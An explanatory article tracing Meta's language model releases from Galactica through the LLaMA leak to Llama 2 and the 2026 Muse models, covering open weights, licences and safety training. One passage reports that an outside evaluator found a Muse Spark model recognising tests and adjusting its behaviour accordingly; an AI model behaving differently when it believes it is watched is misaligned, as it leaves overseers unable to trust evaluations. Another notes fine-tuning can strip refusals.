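# Meta's open-weight AI releases, from Galactica to Llama 4 and after

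## Open weights, iterative deployment and Meta's releases in outline

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Most of Meta's American rivals keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. From 2022 to 2025 Meta mostly let outsiders download its models, at first for research and later for business too. In April 2026 it launched a model that outsiders could not download, and by October it was publishing some models while keeping the most capable for itself.

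That history bears on how to introduce a technology whose faults nobody fully knows in advance. Many AI developers favour releasing early and fixing problems as they appear. Meta also released early, but with open weights, which left it little power to fix a model afterwards. Its releases offer several years of evidence on how much that loss of control matters in practice and what benefits openness brought.

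### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model consists of a design, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the design does with a piece of text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Whatever the model has learned about grammar or chemistry is then stored in the weights.

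Training a model costs far more than copying it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first of Meta's Llama models, reports that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. The result was a file of 65 billion numbers, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard disk.

Someone who has such a file can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's permission or knowledge. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 55 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have. Meta's engineers used quantization to compress each weight to four bits, and with this and other savings they brought the model under 20 gigabytes. At that size, it runs on a personal computer with a single consumer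 graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Larger models need more hardware. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, fits on two top-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them.

The holder can also copy the file and pass it on, so after a few days of downloading the developer has no complete list of who has the model and no way to disable the copies.

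Finally, the holder can change the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behavior, usually with far fewer examples than the original training used. Developers use it for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can use it to make the model better at Portuguese legal documents, for example, or to make it stop refusing. The result is called a derived model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post by the company whose website is the usual place for sharing models, lists the hardware for fine-tuning Glimmer. Adjusting all of the weights takes eight Nvidia H100 processors. LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, takes one. The models and chips differ from those of 2023, so the comparison with LLaMA's 2,048 processors is rough. Even so, people who could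 never have trained a model like this can clearly alter a finished one.

### Open-weight, hosted and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts how they use them. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights. Closed models are normally hosted models, which run only on the provider's servers, where users send their requests.

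Muse Spark, the model of April 2026, was of this second kind. People could use it through Meta's website and app, and a few selected partners could connect their own software to it through an application programming interface, or API. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor use, block accounts, and replace or withdraw the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits the model's refusals on subjects such as biological weapons to filtering of the training data, safety training, and guardrails in the surrounding system. If the weights were released, they would retain the effects of the first two safeguards, although a new owner could try to train them away, but the guardrails would remain on Meta's servers.

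Users can also reach an open-weight model over the internet. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, Groq, Together AI and several other companies offered it through their own services on the same day. Each company decides what to monitor and block.

On paper, "open source" is a stricter label than "open weights", and releasing weights alone does not qualify. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

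Meta has used the term more loosely. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Galactica* that they were open-sourcing their model for scientific text, yet its licence ruled out commercial use. No agreed definition for AI existed then, but Galactica would not meet the first freedom in the later one. Later models fall short in different ways. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues named their data sources and gave the share of each (67 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages), which partly meets the requirement for data information, but the licence again barred commercial use. Muse Glimmer is nearly the reverse case. Its licence lets people do almost anything with the weights, but Meta trained it on text generated by its closed Muse Spark models, and a permissive licence on the weights gives no information about what that text contained.

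### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems early and in steps. The developer releases a system of modest ability, watches how people use it and what goes wrong, corrects the faults, and then releases a more capable one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long described its own policy this way. The reasoning is that tests before release always miss some problems, because testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try, and that it is better to discover those problems in a weak system than in a powerful one. The approach assumes that the harm at each step is tolerable, that someone notices it, and that the developer fixes the problem before releasing the next, more capable system.

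Only the correcting step requires the developer to keep control of the model. Control makes watching easier, since a host can inspect its own logs, but a company that has given its weights away can still learn a good deal from complaints, news stories and published research. When the provider of a hosted model updates the copy on its own servers, every user gets the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can offer an improved version and ask people to switch, but the old file still works for anyone who keeps it. Meta could switch off its public demonstration of Galactica, but had no way to recall the LLaMA weights after they leaked, about a week after release.

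Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that sharing the code would help outside researchers test ways to limit bias, toxic comments and invented facts. If outsiders find a fault and perhaps a remedy, the developer can build the remedy into the next generation. This may well make later models better, but it can't correct a copy whose owner prefers the fault, which is the main concern where the worry is deliberate misuse. A developer can also do more of the correcting before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

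### Meta's main releases

| Date | Model | Size (number of weights) | Access at release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Galactica | 125 million to 120 billion | Public demo; weights for download | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Weights for approved applicants | Non-commercial, for research |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Weights for download | Community licence |
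| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Weights for download | Community licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Weights for download | Community licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109 billion and 400 billion (17 billion active in each) | Weights for download | Community licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Not announced | Meta's website and app; API for selected partners | Closed |
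| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Weights for download | Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Not announced | Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion active) | Weights for download | Muse Model License |

Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open each have two sizes, total and active, because they use only some of their weights at a time. Llama 4 uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which the weights fall into groups and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Maverick has 128 groups and uses 17 billion of its 400 billion weights at each step, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The total number of weights determines how much memory a user needs, and the active number determines how much computing each word takes. Meta also previewed a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, while it was still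 in training.

Meta tightened its release terms before loosening them. Anyone could download Galactica for non-commercial use. Three months later, Meta required researchers to apply for LLaMA and considered each application individually, saying this was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It then opened Llama 2 to businesses under a community licence that it wrote itself. The licence is free for most users but sets conditions and includes a binding list of forbidden uses, the acceptable use policy. Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 4 on similar terms.

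The Muse models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta formed in 2025, and their licence terms vary much more. Glimmer, the smallest, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases closely, called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. The far larger Muse Spark Open has a new licence with some commercial restrictions, under which many developers, though not all, pay nothing. Meta kept Muse Wonder, the most capable of the three, closed.

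In the second half of 2026, Meta gave away less as the model got stronger. Three releases are too few to establish a rule, but the timing fits this pattern. Muse Spark Open is a version of a model Meta was already hosting, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates, and Meta published its weights three days after launching Muse Wonder.

### The kinds of evidence

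The evidence on these releases varies widely in kind. A case report, such as an account of the LLaMA leak, proves that something can happen and often shows how, but estimating how often it happens requires counts, which have their own limits. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the page that still offers the largest Galactica model for download, showed 701 downloads in a single month more than three years after the release, so some people evidently still want the model. But one person may download a file twice, an automated system may do so hundreds of times, and the total leaves out copies that people pass on by other routes.

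Meta's papers and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) give results on tests that Meta chose, for the model as released. They cannot cover the versions that other people later made from it. A test may mislead even about the original model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a nearly finished Muse Spark and found that it often recognised test scenarios as tests and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta investigated and found early signs that this awareness may have changed the model's behaviour on a small share of the alignment tests, none of which affected the decision to launch.

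Experiments by outsiders are better at showing cause and effect. Researchers can download a model, fine-tune it, and measure whether it still refuses the requests it refused before. They cannot measure how many people outside a laboratory do the same. Reports of real misuse provide some evidence of this, but they cover only misuse that somebody noticed, and they seldom establish how much the model added to the harm the culprit could have done with other tools. That added harm is the marginal risk of a release, and much of the argument over open weights is about its size.

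Licence texts show what users agreed to, which may differ from what they did. Public statements likewise record only what a company promised on a given day. In August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta said that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but only the October release confirmed that it had meant it. Press accounts can describe events inside a company that official documents leave out, but they contain mistakes. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, wrote that Meta had provided no performance data for Muse Wonder, although Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had compared the model with its competitors on a range of benchmarks nine days earlier. Capability rankings place a model relative to the frontier, meaning the best models at a given date, and a model's position depends on which tests the ranking includes.

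## The Galactica demo and its withdrawal

Galactica came from a small group inside Meta AI that had begun as a start-up. Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic had founded Papers with Code, a website that matches machine learning papers to their code, and Meta bought it in 2019. By 2022 the group wanted to help scientists in every field cope with more papers than anyone can read. It proposed a language model that would take over much of the work of a search engine. Researchers would ask it to write a review of a subject.

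### The model and its tests

Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 48 million scientific papers supplied 83 per cent of them. Most of the rest came from academic code, reference works, and databases of molecules and proteins. Filtered text from the web archive Common Crawl made up 1 per cent. The team expected a carefully chosen collection to serve science better than a much larger one scraped from the web. They also put special markers around citations in the training text so that a user could ask the model for a reference at any point in a document.

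Galactica outperformed other language models on several tests. It scored 68.2 per cent on recalling equations, against 49.0 per cent for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many weights. The team had used Galactica to suggest citations for the paper and to help write its abstract. They predicted that language models would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

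Other results in the same paper fit that prediction less well. On TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of whether a model gives true answers, the largest Galactica model got 26 per cent right. This was better than the 21 per cent of OPT, an earlier Meta model, but still poor. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason language models do badly on the test. According to The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress*, the model's citations were also unreliable. It picked the right reference between 36.6 and 69.1 per cent of the time, depending on the test, and favoured well-known papers. The paper lists a way to verify the model's output as future work, and calls it critical for any production use.

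### Two days online

The demo opened at galactica.org on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Visitors typed a prompt and got back a literature review, an encyclopaedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). The site introduced Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that anyone could enter text and receive a paper with references and formulas. Some early reactions were enthusiastic. VentureBeat's *What Meta's Galactica missteps mean for GPT-4* quotes Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, who called the model "a true gift to science" and expected its scientific training text to keep it "mostly immune" to the faults of models trained on the web.

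Visitors were using a base model, which is trained to continue text but has had no further training in how to respond to people. Taylor and colleagues had instead mixed some examples of questions and tasks into the main training. Given a title, a base model is most likely to continue with an article in the usual style, whether or not the subject exists. One user entered "The benefits of eating crushed glass" and got an encyclopaedia entry about a research paper of that name, while others got a history of bears in space.

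Nobody would believe those examples, but the outputs that worried scientists were closer to the truth. Mathematicians who use Lean, a program that checks proofs, tried the demo on their own subject and posted the results in the Lean community's publicly archived chat. Johan Commelin asked for Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Galactica produced a statement that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p also divides a, b or c. This looks like number theory, but it is false. If p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, although none of the three numbers is. When Commelin asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known project to check a difficult modern proof in Lean, Galactica described it as a video game from 2007.

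Commelin saw the errors at once, but a student might not have. This was the main objection of Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, who asked the model about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that some answers credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Black expected such text to end up in journal submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it.

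Other critics objected to the demo's offensive output or to the topics it blocked. Tristan Greene, a reporter at The Next Web, said that a one-word prompt was enough to produce antisemitic, homophobic and misogynistic text. Taylor and colleagues had tested for toxic language and found less of it than in comparable models, but their test had the model add only 20 tokens to a given opening, while the demo wrote whole articles on subjects that users picked, sometimes to provoke offensive output. Meta had also put a filter in front of the model. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, although all three are subjects of serious research. Loosening the filter would have addressed his complaint but allowed more of the output Greene objected to.

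Accounts disagree about how long the demo lasted. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) gives three days, as does an MIT Technology Review article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote that Meta withdrew the demo two days after release, which is closer. Commelin's video game is stamped 09:50 on 17 November in the chat archive, so the demo was still running then. Papers with Code announced on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now", and the post's ID, which encodes the time, corresponds to 15:05 UTC that day, shortly after 7 a.m. in California. The three-day figure is right only if the 15th, 16th and 17th each count as a day.

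The announcement thanked people for their feedback and gave no reason for the pause. About two hours later, LeCun said, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

### What went offline and what stayed

Meta withdrew only the website's text generator. The same announcement said that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce its results. In practice, anyone could download the weights without proving that they were a researcher. On launch day, Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, had told its readers that they could download several sizes of the model and run them on their own hardware.

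Hugging Face (2022) keeps a dated log of changes to its page for the largest model. Contributors set up the page on 16 November and kept editing it on the 17th, the day the demo closed. On the 18th a Hugging Face employee disabled the page's widget, which had been another easy way to try the model in a browser, but left the files alone. On 6 December Marcin Kardas, one of the paper's authors, added a new logo. Meta was evidently not trying to remove the model from circulation. The weights are still on the page, and PyPI, the standard catalogue of Python software, still lists Meta's package for running all five sizes.

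The withdrawal affected people unevenly. Anyone with only a web browser lost access at once, while laboratories with enough computing power could keep using the largest model. It needs well over 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, which put it out of reach of most individuals, although the smallest version fits on any laptop. Some groups built on the weights. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Deep-time Digital Earth Science Center trained Galactica further on earth science to make *GeoGalactica*, which they offer on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, even though Galactica's original licence forbids commercial use.

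By closing the site, Meta also lost the ability to see what people asked Galactica and to adjust the filter and warnings for them. Black feared fake papers, and anyone determined to produce them still had the means. The closure did protect casual visitors who might have mistaken a generated article for a real one, and they probably far outnumbered the determined fakers.

### A careless launch or a lost experiment

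A year later Taylor explained the launch in a post that Willison (2023) quotes at length. Eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the staff of other language model teams at the time. Taylor wrote that they were overstretched and "lost situational awareness" when they released a base model "without checks". They had wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, because real questions are useful for fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. The page carried four disclaimers about invented content, and they had trusted people to take the model "warts and all". Journalists instead tested it on subjects far outside science, though Taylor conceded that the team "should have known better".

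Taylor gave Lambert a fuller and less apologetic account in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said the team knew a demo might be premature, but it was competing with much larger groups and saw a demo as the quickest way to collect prompts. The team had also raised the model's temperature setting to 0.7, which made it choose less probable words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse. If Taylor is right, some of the invented references came from a setting that Meta could have changed in minutes. Galactica would still have made things up, since Meta warns in the model card that it often does so, especially about less-cited subjects, and that good training text does not prevent this.

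Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research and one of the leaders the paper thanks for their support, attributed the trouble to expectations. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she called Galactica "absolutely a research project" and said that its release was low-key, but that the public mistook it for a product that would write their papers. Meta took the demo down so that people would not be misled into using it that way. However, LeCun had advertised almost exactly that use on the first day.

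The people responsible largely concede that the launch was careless. It is less clear whether the demo had to close. The press reports document many bad outputs but nobody who came to harm by relying on one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* lists the harmed parties as Meta, Facebook and "minority groups". Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, praised the team for responding quickly but would have preferred limited-access trials before any public demo. Meta could still have moved to something like that on 17 November by limiting access to a few hundred scientists and lowering the sampling temperature. It could then have kept collecting users' questions, the part of the experiment it most wanted, while exposing far fewer people to the model's output.

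OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November is the best evidence that Meta gave up too soon. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods with confidence, yet it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months. The comparison is not quite fair to Galactica's critics, because OpenAI had trained its model to converse, warned about the problem in its announcement, and did not present it as a source of scientific papers. Taylor, though, doubts that extra training would have saved Galactica, and thinks that a company with Meta's reputation could not have started the boom in language models. Ng also thought that distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction, and noted that Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards that year to little criticism. That complicates the case for learning from public feedback, because the reaction to Galactica mixed accurate reports of faults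 with distrust of Facebook, and a developer cannot easily separate the two in 48 hours.

The public outcry may not fully explain the withdrawal. Taylor told Lambert that the criticism was "obviously overblown", but also hinted at undisclosed reasons for the takedown that would astonish people, and was unsure about being free to discuss them. The case does show that a company can switch off a hosted model within days of releasing it, at least when the model is a free demo and no customers depend on it. It is weak evidence that hosting leads to better models, since Meta closed Galactica without repairing it.

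Pineau said Meta had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she told VentureBeat. When asked why researchers had to apply for the LLaMA weights, LeCun said people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone.

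## The leak of the first LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta opened the application process that LeCun blamed on Galactica's critics. It offered all four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, for non-commercial research only. Academics, people working for governments or civil society groups, and industrial research laboratories could apply through a Google form. Meta sent successful applicants a personal link to download the weights.

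In its announcement, Meta argued that most researchers could not afford to run large models, and that this held back work on the models' known faults. It said a smaller model trained on more text would be cheaper to study. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. Meta vetted applicants to prevent misuse, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the arrangement as open. BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) quotes his Facebook post: "Meta is committed to this open model of research."

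Some people who wanted the model disagreed in comments on GitHub, the software-sharing site where Meta had published the code for running LLaMA. One complained on the second day that the rules shut out independent researchers, and added that Einstein had worked in a patent office. Another argued that a small LLaMA would give bad actors nothing new if it performed no better than OPT, an older Meta model that anyone could already download in versions with up to 66 billion parameters.

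### The first days of March

On 1 March, applicants on GitHub were still asking whether Meta had approved anyone. By early on 2 March, some were posting error messages from trying to run the weights. If they were among the first to download the weights, Meta's restrictions lasted about two days at most.

A user called llamanon then posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so shutting down one server doesn't stop the sharing. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday, 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at 9.45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. That was late morning on Thursday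 in New York, so time zones don't explain the difference. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official weights, told The Verge that the leaked files matched them.

Also on 3 March, someone opened a pull request, or proposed change to a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", would add the torrent link beside the link to Meta's application form. It was a joke at Meta's expense, but any visitor could follow the link. A second request offered another set of weights, and on 4 March a third listed copies on Hugging Face.

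The best first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023) and published the text of his interview with The Verge. His torrent download of the weights was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal link Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. Presser had the model running within about half an hour and publicized the link, which Meta disabled within two hours.

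At about two in the morning, during a party with friends, Presser went down to the basement and copied the weights to Cloudflare, whose storage service did not charge for downloads. The four models came to about 235 gigabytes, and most hosts would have billed him for every copy downloaded. Ninety minutes later his download script worked again, and he assumed that thousands of people used it. He also thought Meta could easily identify the leaker by looking up whom it had sent the link to, though Analytics India Magazine found no sign in the following days that Meta had acted.

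### The takedown requests

On 6 March Meta began asking Hugging Face to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted a notice of one such request and asked Meta and the page's owner to respond in public, "for accountability and transparency". Hugging Face took down the copies listed in the pull request, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* attributes to GitHub a notice that Delangue shared. The notice is almost identical in wording to the one on Hugging Face, so Vice probably confused the two sites.

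Two weeks later, on 20 March, OpSec Online, a company acting for Meta (2023), sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, although it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Other users had copied his project on GitHub. OpSec had looked at some of the copies and believed that most or all infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. This removed a short script and its copies, but the weights themselves were on Cloudflare and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them.

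Presser had already explained in *llama-dl*, the notes that accompanied the script, why removal would fail. "The torrent isn't going anywhere," he wrote, adding that determined people could get the model with or without his help.

Copies survived even on Hugging Face, which had cooperated. About two years later, the user nyanko7's page *LLaMA-65B* still offered what appear to be the weights of the largest model. Its eight main files total 130 gigabytes, the expected size of 65 billion weights at 16 bits each. The uploader had listed the files as a dataset, which may have helped them escape attention. Another page, luoyt99's *testllama*, lists their last update as 3 March 2023, so this copy went up before Meta sent its first request.

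Meta also seems to have tolerated some copies. One of them, huggyllama's *llama-7b*, offers the smallest model to people who already have Meta's approval but have lost their files or cannot convert them. It relies on visitors to be honest about having that approval. The page has shown 193,615 downloads in a single month, so Meta would have little trouble finding it if it wanted to remove it.

### What people built

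Many of the first users were disappointed. One asked LLaMA about the meaning of life, and the reply included "I'm not really a party girl." Like Galactica, LLaMA was a base model, and people were talking to it as if it were ChatGPT. Presser thought that the settings in Meta's sample code worsened the problem. They made the model choose improbable words too often and did nothing to discourage repetition, so it would go on about the same thing indefinitely. He published better settings by 7 March and judged the results close to GPT-3. Meta had hoped that outsiders would help improve its models, and Presser did so independently, without ever going through its application process.

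Hardware was the other obstacle. The smallest model at first needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but over the first weekend users compressed it enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Presser quotes another user who ran the largest model on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. It didn't include Meta's weights, so users had to get them elsewhere. Justine Tunney (2023), a contributor who had helped make the program load models faster, told new users in April to request access from Meta. Some presumably used the torrent instead. The program long outlasted the model it was written for, and its developers were still releasing new versions in November 2026.

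Researchers at Stanford University, taking a more official route, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using a method in which another language model writes most of the training examples. They announced the result, Alpaca, in mid-March. On 6 March Presser had predicted that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so, and a rough version appeared about a week later. Stanford published the method but held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. The article complains that such restrictions bind conscientious researchers while bad actors ignore them.

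Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, this misuse did not depend on the leak, and Meta's vetting failed to prevent it.

### Warnings, and a letter from two senators

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more worried about unknown abilities. He argued that developers did not fully understand what these models could do, so each widely distributed model gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place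 of all", because most of the public still had no easy access to LLaMA but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

Others doubted that much harm would follow. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who study exaggerated claims about AI, pointed out that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, yet no documented cases seemed to exist. They did not count students' cheating or AI-written spam sites, because the people responsible do not intend harm. Presser recalled that similar alarm about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 had come to little, but he wrote that models might become too dangerous to share within the next ten years. In February 2024, about a year after the leak, a group that included Kapoor and Narayanan still found the research insufficient to establish how much open models added to risks such as targeted phishing.

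Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, raised a different objection in The Verge. She had spent years making models openly available, but she thought the leak would do harm by breaking the trust between companies and the academics they share research with. She expected companies to be less willing to release anything if people ignored their conditions.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology and privacy, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They accepted that open models can help science and competition, but complained that Meta should have expected the leak and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate, 2023). As an example of the missing safeguards, they said that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

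The senators could cite only mild misuse of LLaMA by then. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the dating app, and Stanford had closed Alpaca's public demo after it gave false and troubling answers. The news article they cite for the closure also mentions rising costs. Their criticism of the release itself was stronger. Meta had sent complete copies of the model to an undisclosed number of people and had no further safeguard once one of them broke the rules. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an API or on its own machines. Either option would have kept the weights under Meta's control but prevented some of the research that needs direct access to them.

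The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press, but that week he told employees that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*. Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, noted that a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a better model with 40 billion parameters, and concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. His argument is fair for June, but in March people had no equally good model to download.

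### Whether the leak led to Llama 2

On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and for most businesses to use. The leak may have forced this decision, since vetting applicants made little sense once everyone could get the original model.

Meta had leaned towards openness before the leak. In 2022 it put most sizes of OPT and all of Galactica online, and the restricted release of LLaMA broke with this practice. Zuckerberg also declared his commitment to open research a week before the torrent appeared. After the leak, a spokesperson defended vetting, telling Vice that Meta still believed its "current release strategy" balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. Zuckerberg took the same position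 in remarks to employees in June. In none of these statements did Meta present the leak as a reason to open up further.

In March, 17 days after the leak, Meta was still trying to remove Presser's script, so it had evidently not yet decided that restricting the weights was pointless. The leak also does not explain the commercial terms of Llama 2. People with the torrent had the files but no right to build a business on them, and Meta had to choose to grant that right. The senators mentioned a possible motive when they noted that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success.

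Some people suspected Meta of arranging the leak. A commenter under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* asked whether it was a publicity stunt, because the pull request with the torrent link had stayed on Meta's own page for days. Meta was oddly slow to remove the pull request, but it had shut off the leaker's download link within two hours of Presser's announcement and then pursued copies on two other sites. Presser, who had seen that download link, thought the leaker was an approved applicant from outside the company.

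A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The leak gave Meta an unplanned trial of open release. Within weeks, outsiders had made LLaMA cheaper to run and fine-tuned it to follow instructions, while the predicted wave of misuse had not appeared. Anyone inside Meta who wanted to publish the next model could have used those months as evidence. Only an internal document or an account from someone involved could confirm that they did and that it changed the decision.

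## What Meta's papers and model cards report, from Llama 2 to Llama 4

When Meta opened Llama 2 to the public, it stopped vetting applicants, which had been a weak protection. From then on, it could fix a model for every user only before uploading it. Its technical papers and model cards describe what it tested before release, and they often include unflattering results. But because Meta chose the tests and what to publish, these documents are better evidence of what it checked than of how safe the models were.

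### Llama 2 and its red team

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion weights. Meta trained them all on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text and used none of its own users' data. It tried to leave out sites with a lot of personal information but kept toxic writing, which one classifier flagged in about 0.2 per cent of documents. The team argued that a model trained on some hate speech is easier to turn into a hate-speech detector, and had found that such models need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour.

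Each size came in two forms. The base model only continued text, as Galactica did, while Llama 2-Chat had further training in how to answer people and when to refuse. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes hateful text about groups of people, 24.6 per cent of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 21.8 per cent for the largest LLaMA and 0.01 per cent for the chat version. Meta published both forms, so people could download Llama 2 without the safety training, and it advised those who used the base model to add their own safeguards.

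Hired annotators began the chat training by writing examples of good answers, 27,540 in all. They then wrote prompts, compared two answers to each and marked the better one, more than 1.4 million times. Meta used these choices to train reward models, which give any answer a score. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher, and it grows when the scores are the wrong way round. Meta then adjusted the chat model to produce high-scoring answers. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. A clear explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21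 for safety.

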